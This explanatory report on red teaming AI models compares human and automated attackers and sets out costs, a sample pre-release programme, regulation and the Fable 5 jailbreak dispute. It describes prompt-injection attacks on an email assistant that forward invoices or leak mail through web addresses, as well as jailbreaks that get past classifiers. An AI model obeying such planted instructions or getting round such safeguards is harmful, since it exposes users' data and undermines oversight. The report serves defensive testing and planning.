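*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones. The researchers analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Its 30 challenges included getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. The researchers treated each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they automated at least part of the attack, and 47.6% of those in which they worked only by hand. The success rate was 76.9% for fully automated attacks and 63.1% for partly automated ones.

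In one challenge, a program made 614 attempts to access a protected database table before a slightly misspelled request worked. In another, a person needed only 12 attempts because they thought to present the request as a guessing game.

But users chose their own method, and the two groups made very different efforts. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. The researchers also used the number of requests to classify sessions, at first labelling those with more than 1,000 as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after five tries therefore counted as a manual failure. The gap of 22 percentage points may reflect persistence as much as automation. People who can write attack software are probably also more skilled than the average user. However, users mostly automated the harder challenges, which biases the comparison against automation.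 Dreadnode offers automated red teaming, so it has an interest in the result.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got the opposite result. They compared human and automated attacks in 29 scenarios where the attacker had to hijack an AI agent by indirect prompt injection. The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants. The automated attacks came from an evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. At least one person succeeded in every scenario. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and a standard attack that didn't adapt succeeded in none.

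This comparison favours the crowd, because hundreds of people could each make a fresh start, while the search had only one run. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. Real runs would often fail in the same scenarios, so the improvement would be smaller. But Nasr and colleagues saw a lot of variation between runs and believe extra ones would help significantly. Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

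Even that comparison isn't exact. The participants didn't know that a defence might be present, while the search had access to the confidence scores of some of the classifiers it was meant to evade. The participants also spent more time on some scenarios than on others. The search tried many languages, formats and disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its successful attempts.

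The third study suggests that human and automated attackers find different things. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) paid seven experienced red teamers to hijack agents doing banking tasks. They also ran two automated attackers, one that learned short endings to add to an attack and one that wrote and refined whole attacks. Then they replayed every attack on every model. The percentages below are the shares of tasks on which at least one attack worked without the defence the researchers were studying.

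| Model | Attacks by people | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

On GPT-5.4 mini, automated attacks broke many tasks that the experts hadn't. The first column covers 42 tasks and the second 45, but three extra tasks can't account for a difference that large. Automated attacks found no additional failures on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. They had been developed on weaker models, not on these two, so this result shows only that those attacks didn't carry over.

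Differences in task, effort and feedback explain most of the apparent conflict. Many of Crucible's puzzles rewarded trying hundreds of small variations, which people rarely have the patience for. In the second study, the defences had already stopped the standard attack, and a crowd had many more chances to find one that worked. An attacker's ability to adapt matters at least as much as whether it is human. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker targeting customer-management agents succeeded about 37% of the time on its first try and more than 85% within three rounds of revision. A developer who compared people with a scanner that makes only one attempt would badly underestimate automated testing.

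People and software also tend to receive different instructions. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), people are usually asked to use their expertise in a chat window, while automated attackers are given general descriptions of harm and API access to many kinds of system. Some of the difference between their findings must come from what they were told to look for.

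The success rates aren't comparable either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such a rate can count as a measure of a system's safety. Crucible's 69.5% is the share of users' attempts at puzzles that were successful, however many tries each took, while the evolutionary search's 69% is the share of scenarios in which it was successful, with a limit of 800 queries.

The balance may also change as models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They measured the gap between attacker and target on a general knowledge test, and fitted a curve that in simplified form is:

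log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b × gap

Here p is the attack success rate, measured as the share of harmful requests that the attacker got the target to fulfil within a set number of tries. The constants a and b depend on the target. With the invented values a = 0 and b = 1, an attacker equal to its target would succeed half the time. An attacker two units behind would succeed 12% of the time, and one four units behind 2% of the time.

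Panfilov and colleagues predict from this curve that human red teamers will become less effective, because people's abilities stay the same while models improve. But they tested no people and represented a human attacker by a single test score, although real testers use software, share tricks and learn from failure. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study still broke 14% of tasks on Opus 4.7 in 2026. Stronger models were better attackers, so a developer that keeps using last year's attacker model to test this year's model will probably see the attacker's success rate fall even if the safeguards haven't improved.

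### The four approaches side by side

Entries with an asterisk are inferences, while reported results support the others.

| | Internal | External | Community | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at finding | Weaknesses in unfinished versions and single layers | Specialist harms, and attacks the staff hadn't considered | Surprising tricks that work on many models | Variations on a known weakness, and failures that occur rarely |
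| Typical blind spot | Problems that follow from the builders' assumptions | Whatever the agreed access or time leaves out | Harms that earn no prize* | Harms the judge can't recognise, and tactics outside the design |
| Access needed | Any version, including its internals | What the developer agrees to give | A stable version, usually with safeguards on | An API is enough, but feedback from the safeguards helps |
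| Speed | Hours or days to a first finding* | Days to weeks | Weeks, plus preparation | Minutes to days once the software works* |
| Main cost | Salaries | Experts' hours | Prizes, judging and running the models* | Computing, and people to check the results |
| Repeatability | Fair, if testers keep good records* | Low, until someone turns the findings into tests | Low for the contest, high for the attacks it collects | High for stored attacks, lower for a new search |

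An open contest also attracts fewer skilled attackers than its number of entrants suggests. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 504 people registered and 217 took part. About 98% of the active players completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. That is still more than 70 people, and a developer needs only one to find a weakness. The low completion rate would matter more in a contest with few entrants or a much harder target.

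Repeatability has a drawback too, because a stored attack leaves out the same details every time it is run. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate sets of attacks for testing models. They concluded that the way these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, a stored attack on the homework helper might test whether it gives a teenager dieting advice, but include no sign that the teenager has an eating disorder.

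### What the work costs

Zhang and colleagues are unusual in publishing the cost of expert attackers. Their seven red teamers, hired through a specialist company, worked 144 hours for about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, so each successful strategy cost about $52. Anthropic doesn't give the fee for Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable 5.1, but the same hourly rate gives an estimate of a little over $10,000.

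Permanent staff can cost more per hour. Anthropic advertised a salary of $320,000 to $850,000 for its red team, which is $160 to $425 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, before overheads. But employees don't need weeks to learn the system, and they are still there when engineers want to test a fix.

Prizes can be small, but they are only part of what a contest costs. Nasr and colleagues' contest paid $14,600 to its top seven entrants, plus $200 per challenge for the shortest successful attack. As with Gray Swan's contests, those sums leave out the cost of judging and running the models. Scoring can also waste effort if the developer cares only whether an attack works. The contest gave more points for shorter attacks, to keep entrants experimenting, so some people must have spent time shortening attacks that already worked.

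Automated testing varies most in cost. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 GPU hours, so each dollar in the hourly price of a GPU would add more than $700,000 to the cost. A small search costs far less, but Zhang and colleagues still limited one of their automated searches to 25 tasks to save money. People also have to check what the software finds. At $139 an hour, 90 hours of reading flagged answers would cost roughly $12,500, which could easily exceed the computing cost of a modest search.

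### The strain on testers

Red teaming can harm the people who do it. Unlike content moderators, who look at disturbing material that others have made, red teamers have to think of it themselves and coax a model into producing it. They may spend hours writing as an abuser or a white supremacist. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red teamers.

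Red teaming may distress people even when they know the other party is a machine. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes an experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though less when they could communicate with her only by text. This evidence is indirect, since red teaming isn't the same as giving shocks. Experiences also differ, and the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study mostly felt positive about their tasks. Nobody knows how common serious harm is, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that there is little psychological research on red teamers or on how the risk varies with the severity of the material.

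Employers can reduce the strain without waiting for that research. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists breaks, mood monitoring, warnings about sensitive content, and the freedom to opt out or choose topics. These measures cost money because they reduce the hours each person spends attacking. A developer that buys testing from a contractor should put them in the contract so that a rushed project manager can't quietly drop them. Anthropic says it does this with the platforms that supply its crowdworkers.

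Automation could take over repetitive work, such as writing hundreds of variations on a racist joke. But if people then only read the worst answers the software selects, their work may become more distressing. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement and wellbeing instead of replacing people. For example, software could discard obvious duplicates and limit how many severe cases each person reads in a day.

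### Which approach to use

For a rare specialist harm, such as help with a biological weapon, the developer should hire outside experts unless it already employs them, because few other people can judge the answers. Anthropic's minimum of 100 hours per field would cost about $14,000 at Zhang and colleagues' rate, though biosecurity specialists may charge more. Keeping the same experts from one model to the next is useful. SecureBio, for example, recognised the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra partly from its results on the previous model. An open contest is a poor choice here because it would spread dangerous findings among strangers. If the harm is familiar and only the failure is rare, such as a bad answer once in 10,000 ordinary requests, the developer needs automated testing, because no expert will ask often enough.

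For a harm that is common in many languages, such as abuse of a religious minority, developers should use automated testing and put local people in charge of the content. A test covering 20 languages, with 200 requests in each and five tries per request, would produce 20,000 replies. Speakers of each language would write the first examples and the scoring rules, then read 100 replies in their language, including some that the automated judge had marked harmless. At two minutes a reply, the reading would take about 67 hours in total. The people who recognise such abuse most easily are often its targets, so they should be able to decline the work or stop at any time. The developer should also pay them as experts rather than treat them as community volunteers.

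An agent that reads web pages should be tested by both software and people. An automated attacker can try thousands of planted instructions and revise the ones that nearly work. The test should check what the agent did, not just what it reported. Once engineers have fixed what the software finds, skilled people should attack the repaired version, either under contract or in a contest. There is a strong case for paying for both, because people succeeded where the evolutionary search failed, and automated attackers broke tasks on GPT-5.4 mini that seven experts hadn't. If there is money for only one, an adaptive automated attacker is probably the better choice for an agent that changes every week, and human experts for one that can move money. A scan with fixed attacks isn't a substitute for either.

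After a late change to a classifier, the developer's own staff should run automated tests on the complete product. These should send the same stored attacks to the old and new versions, add fresh variations, and include harmless requests to check whether false alarms have increased. An automated attacker that can detect when it has been blocked, like the one Anthropic used on Fable 5.1, can look for ways round the new classifier. With two days left before launch, there is no time to organise a contest or negotiate a new contract, but a few experienced employees can still spend an afternoon on tactics that the software doesn't use, such as spreading a task over several conversations. If the classifier covers a field they don't understand, such as virology, the developer should send the new version to outside experts who already have access, and wait for their answer before launch.

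## Combining the four into a pre-release programme

A developer with the resources for all four approaches also has to decide on their order. The most sensible order is for staff to probe early versions by hand, automated attacks to expand on what the staff found, outsiders to test a nearly final version, and bounty participants to look for remaining flaws. Each finding becomes a regression test as soon as someone confirms it, so the test suite grows throughout the programme.

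Cost is the main reason for this order. Staff go first because they can test a version too unfinished to send outside, while engineers can still change the model's training. Automated attackers need goals, scoring rules and preferably some working attacks, which the staff can supply. Outside experts are expensive, so it would be wasteful to have them spend days on weaknesses that software could find overnight. The bounty comes last because entrants need a stable product and easy weaknesses would use up the prize money.

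The stages should overlap, though. If an outside biologist discovers that a model can provide dangerous information, the developer may have to change its training, and a week before launch is too late for that. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. Outsiders with rare knowledge should get a short early test as well as a longer one near the end.

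### What each group passes on and what it keeps back

The staff should hold back about a quarter of the attacks that worked and give the rest to the people who run the automated attacker, along with a goal and a rule for recognising success. If the automated attacker never finds anything like the withheld attacks, its search is too narrow, and the developer can widen it before relying on the tool.

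Outside testers need the threat model, a description of the safeguards and a list of the areas nobody has tested. They shouldn't see the staff's successful attacks until they have spent about half their time searching alone, because a list of known attacks encourages people to look for similar ones. This costs some duplicated work, but the overlap gives the developer a rough estimate of what remains. Suppose the outsiders receive a version with ten weaknesses that the staff know about and haven't yet fixed. The outsiders find eight weaknesses, five of which are on the staff's list. They have found half of what the staff found, so if they are equally good at finding everything else, their eight are about half of the total:

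estimated total = 10 × 8 / 5 = 16

Together the two groups know of 13 weaknesses, which leaves about three that neither has found. The real number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy weaknesses first. Any estimate from numbers this small is also unreliable.

Outsiders should report each serious finding as soon as they can reproduce it, as SecureBio did with its early report on GPT-6.2 Astra, but they needn't hand over every prompt they used. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their legal duties. Its signatories promise not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs, or the model's outputs, without permission. A developer that read those exchanges could train the model on private test questions, or block individual attacks before the evaluators had reported them.

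Bounty entrants should get the rules and the conditions for success but none of the earlier attacks. Some will report weaknesses the developer already knows about, so the developer should keep a dated list of known weaknesses to prove when a report is a duplicate.

The engineers who write a fix need the successful attack, the conditions under which it worked and an explanation of why it worked, if anyone has one. But the testers should hold back some variants of the attack for the retest, so that the engineers can't fit the fix to all of them.

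### Turning a finding into a regression test

A test for an agent has to recreate the whole situation, including the inbox, the web pages and the user's request, rather than just store a prompt. It also needs a clear rule for when the attack has succeeded, such as a message reaching the attacker's address. It should record which version the attack worked on, how often it worked and who is responsible for the fix. Each test needs a harmless counterpart, such as a genuine email asking the user to forward a form, so that a fix that blocks everything will fail.

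The number of runs depends on how often the attack used to work. If it succeeded with probability p and the fix did nothing, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. To get that chance below 5%, the developer needs:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

Nine runs are enough to check the fix for an attack that used to work 30% of the time. An attack that worked 5% of the time needs 59 runs, and one that worked 1% of the time needs 299. A developer that runs every test ten times will therefore often believe it has fixed a rare failure when it hasn't.

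### Ten weeks with an email and browsing assistant

Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant that can read and send a user's email and browse the web. The developer trains its own model and has agreed on a written scope before the first week. Testers work in an isolated environment, using accounts full of made-up emails. Figures in this example are invented unless they come from a named source.

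| Weeks | Who | Version | Work | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Four staff testers | Early builds, with and without filters | Attack by hand | 360 hours |
| 3–6 | Two engineers with an automated attacker | Each week's build | Vary known attacks and search for new ones | 200 hours, plus 75 hours of checking results; 6,000 GPU hours |
| 5–8 | Six outside testers | Nearly final version, updated once in week 7 | Search alone for two weeks, then with the staff's findings | 480 hours, plus 48 in reserve |
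| 7–8 | About 150 bounty entrants | Complete product under another name | Try to steal private data or send messages | Up to $50,000 in prizes; 60 staff hours of judging |
| 9 | The staff testers | Release candidate | Retest | 120 hours; 500 GPU hours |
| 10 | The staff testers | Version for release | Run the regression tests again and write the report | 80 hours |

The developer's staff spend 895 hours on testing, not counting the engineers who write the fixes. The outsiders would cost about $73,000 at the rate Zhang and colleagues paid their red teamers. The automated attacker makes 60,000 attempts, each taking six GPU minutes. The programme uses 6,500 GPU hours in total, less than 1% of what OpenAI used to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

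The outsiders have four weeks because the Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. The top prize in the bounty is $25,000, the most that Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. Anthropic invited researchers from an earlier programme. A developer that can't show an unreleased product to strangers could do the same, but it would lose some of the variety of an open bounty.

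The first finding comes in week 2, when a staff tester plants an email that looks like a delivery notice but contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice to a stranger. When the user asks for a summary of new messages, the assistant forwards the invoice in 6 of 20 runs. The automated attacker spends its first week on variations and finds the same weakness in calendar invitations and attached documents. Software can check the outbox to see whether the invoice left, so people have to read few of these results.

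Early in week 4, engineers add a classifier that stops the task whenever something the assistant reads appears to contain an instruction to send a message. This blocks the attack, but many genuine emails contain such instructions, such as a request to send a signed form to an accountant. The assistant now wrongly refuses 44 of 400 ordinary tasks, up from 8, and the limit set in the scope is 16.

The engineers replace the classifier with extra training that teaches the model to show the user the recipient and ask for confirmation if the address came from something it read. Wrongful refusals fall to 12. In the retest, the original attack fails in all 60 runs, and 2 of the 300 variants the staff had kept back succeed, which is within the scope's limit of 1%. Both become regression tests. However, users who see many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them.

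A similar cycle led Anthropic to add a cyber classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The new classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't show how well it blocks other techniques. The classifier also made false alarms more common. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards before Anthropic restored public access to the model on 1 July.

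When Anthropic later loosened the biology classifier, it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful content. Developers need to make this check when they loosen a safeguard, just as they need to test for false alarms when they tighten one.

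The outsiders make the second finding in week 6, still working without the staff's list. They plant a web page that gets the assistant to copy text from the user's emails into the address of the next page it visits. The owner of that next page can then read the text. The attack works in 4 of 40 runs. The staff had missed it because two of them tested email and the other two tested browsing, and nobody tested the two together.

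This time the engineers change the browser's ordinary code so that the assistant can open only addresses that the user typed or that appeared as links. The outsiders receive the new version in week 7 and attack it with their own variants, but none succeed in 60 runs. The bounty brings in more versions of the email attack but no new kind of weakness.

### A late change to the model

On Monday of week 9, the developer replaces the model with a newer checkpoint that handles calendars better. The product looks the same, but some of the evidence now applies to a model that will not be released.

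| Evidence from weeks 1–8 | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests and the 400 ordinary tasks | Yes, all of them | The results depend on the model's behaviour |
| Automated search for new attacks | Yes, for three days | Earlier attacks had adapted to the old model |
| Outsiders' manual testing | In part, using the 48 reserved hours | They should concentrate on tasks that combine email and browsing |
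| Tests of what the model can do without safeguards | Only if a short benchmark run or the training record suggests new abilities | A better calendar doesn't by itself make an attacker more capable |
| Tests of the limit on web addresses | No, apart from checking that the code is unchanged and switched on | Ordinary code enforces the limit, whatever the model does |
| The bounty | No, but replay the attacks that worked | There is no time for another, and the old attacks are still useful |
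| Threat models and scoring rules | No | The product has no new tools or users |

The Code of Practice sets out when a new model is similar enough to an assessed one to skip some of the work. The new model must have no materially different way of causing serious harm, and its scores on light benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher. It must also have no known difference, such as in its design or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. These criteria are a reasonable starting point for judging a late change, but benchmarks of ability can miss that a model has stopped refusing, as an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had on DNA screening.

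In the example, one regression test fails. Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation work in 9 of 60 runs because the new checkpoint asks for confirmation less reliably. The engineers could train it again, but that would produce another model that needs the same tests. The developer decides to release the old checkpoint and save the calendar improvement for the next version. The evidence from weeks 1 to 8 then applies to the release, provided someone checks that the released build is the one the testers used.

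### A version for a small company

A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't retrain it or get a helpful-only version. But the company does control its instructions to the model, the tools it connects and the permissions it grants. Suppose five people are building an email assistant for dental practices. They should start with the model's system card, but they can't rely on it to assess their product, because the developer hasn't tested their tools or their customers' inboxes.

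Their cheapest safeguard is to remove permissions. If the assistant can draft messages but only a receptionist can send them, many attacks become much less harmful. Two people then spend three days attacking the product by hand. One of them spends another 20 hours setting up an open-source toolkit such as PyRIT to run adaptive attacks, with a $500 limit on model use. An outside specialist tests the result for two days, which would cost about $2,200 at Zhang and colleagues' rate. A limit on these hours matters because a small team could easily spend months on testing.

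A published email address for reports can replace a bounty, as long as someone reads the messages. The company also needs about 30 regression tests with harmless counterparts, and should run them after every change, including updates to the underlying model. If the provider allows it, the company should fix the model version so that the model doesn't change without notice. It should also ask the provider for permission before testing, because a burst of attacks may get its account suspended. If it finds a weakness in the model itself, it should report it to the provider.

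The OWASP manual can serve as a checklist, since it covers applications and agents as well as models. Its phases start with planning and mapping what an attacker could reach, and end with reporting and repair. They include testing for persistence, which a small team could easily forget. In this case, the team would check whether a malicious email still influences the assistant the next day.

### What the law requires and what companies have promised

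Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must conduct and document adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this duty applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Using such a model wouldn't by itself make the dental company subject to the duty, although other laws, such as those on data protection, would still apply. The duty took effect in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access or by recalling a model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

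Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers, but the Code of Practice does. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed, or they search early and still can't find anyone suitable. If they can't find anyone, they must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. Internal and outside evaluators should get suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also test their safeguards against attacks, including jailbreaks, and keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

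The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A contractor that earns most of its income from one developer might not qualify, so the developer in the ten-week example should check this before signing a contract.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting their legal duties. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

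California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also imposes duties, mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire any. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit this law and the EU's Code. It says risk assessment may happen during development and after release as well as before it.

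US federal policy relies on voluntary arrangements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on managing AI risks, but companies do not have to follow it. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that allow it to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

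The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create a compulsory licence or approval.

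The 30 days come before the partners' early access, not just before the public launch. If the assistant's developer wanted partners to have the model from week 7, a full government test would have to begin in week 2 or 3, when only early builds exist. The framework's details are hard to plan for. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework in August but still hadn't published it by 10 September. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

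The government has power over a release even when the framework is voluntary. Ten days after the order, it put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. When the controls ended, the company promised designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

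In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### How a programme goes wrong

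Most failures of management give some warning before the launch.

| Failure | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders arrive too late | Their first report is due after the last date for changing the model | Book them before week 1 and ask for early findings |
| The tested version isn't the released one | The build numbers differ, or nobody recorded them | Put the build number on every result and compare it on launch day |
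| Findings have no owner | A finding appears in two weekly reports without a name or a date beside it | Let no finding into the log without both |
| Fixes fit only the reported prompt | The original attack fails, but the variants kept back work almost as often as before | Find the cause, and retest with variants the engineers haven't seen |
| Groups copy one another | Nearly all the outsiders' findings are already on the staff's list | Check who saw the list and when |
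| Regression tests no longer work | Nothing has failed for several versions | Run them on an old version with known weaknesses |

Some warning signs have an innocent explanation. If outsiders who never saw the staff's list find almost nothing new, the staff may have done a thorough job. Regression tests may keep passing because the fixes are good. Running the tests on an old, vulnerable version would show whether this is the case, because if the attacks fail there too, the tests are faulty.

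Failing to assign findings to an owner may be the hardest failure to correct, because a log can look complete while nobody acts on it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the company ignored those concerns. In company emails, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A programme lead can reduce this risk by assigning every serious finding to a named engineer and setting a date after which it goes automatically to whoever decides on the release.

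## Deciding on release: how much a clean result proves

The person who decides on a launch has a log of repaired flaws and, if things have gone well, a final round of testing that found nothing serious. This clean result may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that nobody tried the right attack. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after testing found no universal jailbreak, but had to switch the model off three days later.

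### Fable 5's first three weeks

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a failure of Fable 5's safeguards could have been serious. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Its own red teamers and outsiders then attacked the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) concluded in the system card for the two models that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, "though not impossible".

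Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Shortly afterwards, Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, announced a bypass that used several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots and said the method had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which works on nearly all language models, but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources.

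Much of this dispute is about definitions. Pliny apparently got past a model-level safeguard, while Anthropic was defending the system-level ones. Anthropic was also judging an attack on its own product, and screenshots don't show how often a technique works or which model wrote the answer. Which model answered matters because Anthropic's apps send requests blocked on Fable 5 to an older model. An outside evaluator could have settled more of the argument by rerunning the technique and comparing the answers with what anyone can look up.

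Amazon's report of a bypass had much larger consequences. The bypass got Fable 5 to find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. After learning of it, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

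Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also produced more false alarms. The government let a group of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How the government, Anthropic and the critics saw it

The government treated the bypass as a matter of national security. When the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The word "approve" is striking because the testing framework the White House had announced only ten days before the controls was voluntary. There is still a case for what the government did, because on 12 June it was hard to know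 how far the technique reached, and the model behind the safeguards was unusually dangerous.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It tested less capable models on the vulnerabilities Amazon reported, and reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. The bypass would therefore score about zero on capability gain, one of the four severity criteria Anthropic proposed that month. This is strong evidence about the vulnerabilities Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about the technique, because someone might have used it on harder targets that older models can't handle. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but its published comparison covers only Amazon's examples.

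Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the suspension. A strong safeguard can still have a flaw, so the testers' view and the suspension are compatible, but together they show that officials had no agreed way to base a decision on a test result.

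Critics focused on this gap. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* argues that the main lesson is the lack of a set process for US approval of the most advanced models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig sees an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Anthropic partly agrees with the critics. It wants a durable, transparent process and binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

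Amazon's technique is compatible with what Anthropic said about its safeguards, so the testing before release hadn't failed by that measure. Anthropic had claimed that the safeguards were very hard to break, and it warned at launch that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks. On 30 June it still knew of no universal jailbreak, and it expected people to find many minor ones and some narrow harmful ones. But the tests couldn't establish how many narrow bypasses remained or how soon an outsider would find one, and nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass had to be before the government would step in.

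### What 10,000 failed attacks can prove

Simple arithmetic gives some idea of what a clean result leaves open. Suppose 10,000 attacks on a release candidate have all failed. If every attack had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the formula for retesting a fix applies here too. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives, for a large n,

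p ≈ 3 / n

If all n attacks in a test fail, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the success rate. For 10,000 failed attacks, the bound is 0.03%. If people then make a million similar attempts on the released product, about 300 successes would still be consistent with the clean result.

The figure of 300 successes is only an upper bound. The true rate may be zero, or it may be one in 100,000. At one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 attempts would find no successes about 90% of the time, yet a million attempts would produce about ten. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million attacks, all of them failures. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every success. If the judge misses a tenth of them, the upper bound rises to about 333 successes in a million attempts.

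The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. Suppose outside testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries occurred randomly at a steady average rate, the upper bound on that rate would be three per 1,000 hours, or about one every 333 hours. After release, a hundred people spending four hours each would put in 400 hours in one evening.

Attackers who adapt make these bounds much too optimistic. The tests may also not be independent. An automated attacker can reach 10,000 attempts by writing 200 versions of each of 50 ideas. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run 50 tests, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.03%.

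Attackers of the released product also don't pick their attempts at random from the same collection. They learn from each refusal, so their chance of success rises. Once one of them has a working jailbreak, they can repeat and share it. A technique that no tester tried could then succeed almost every time, so a million attempts could bring far more than 300 successes.

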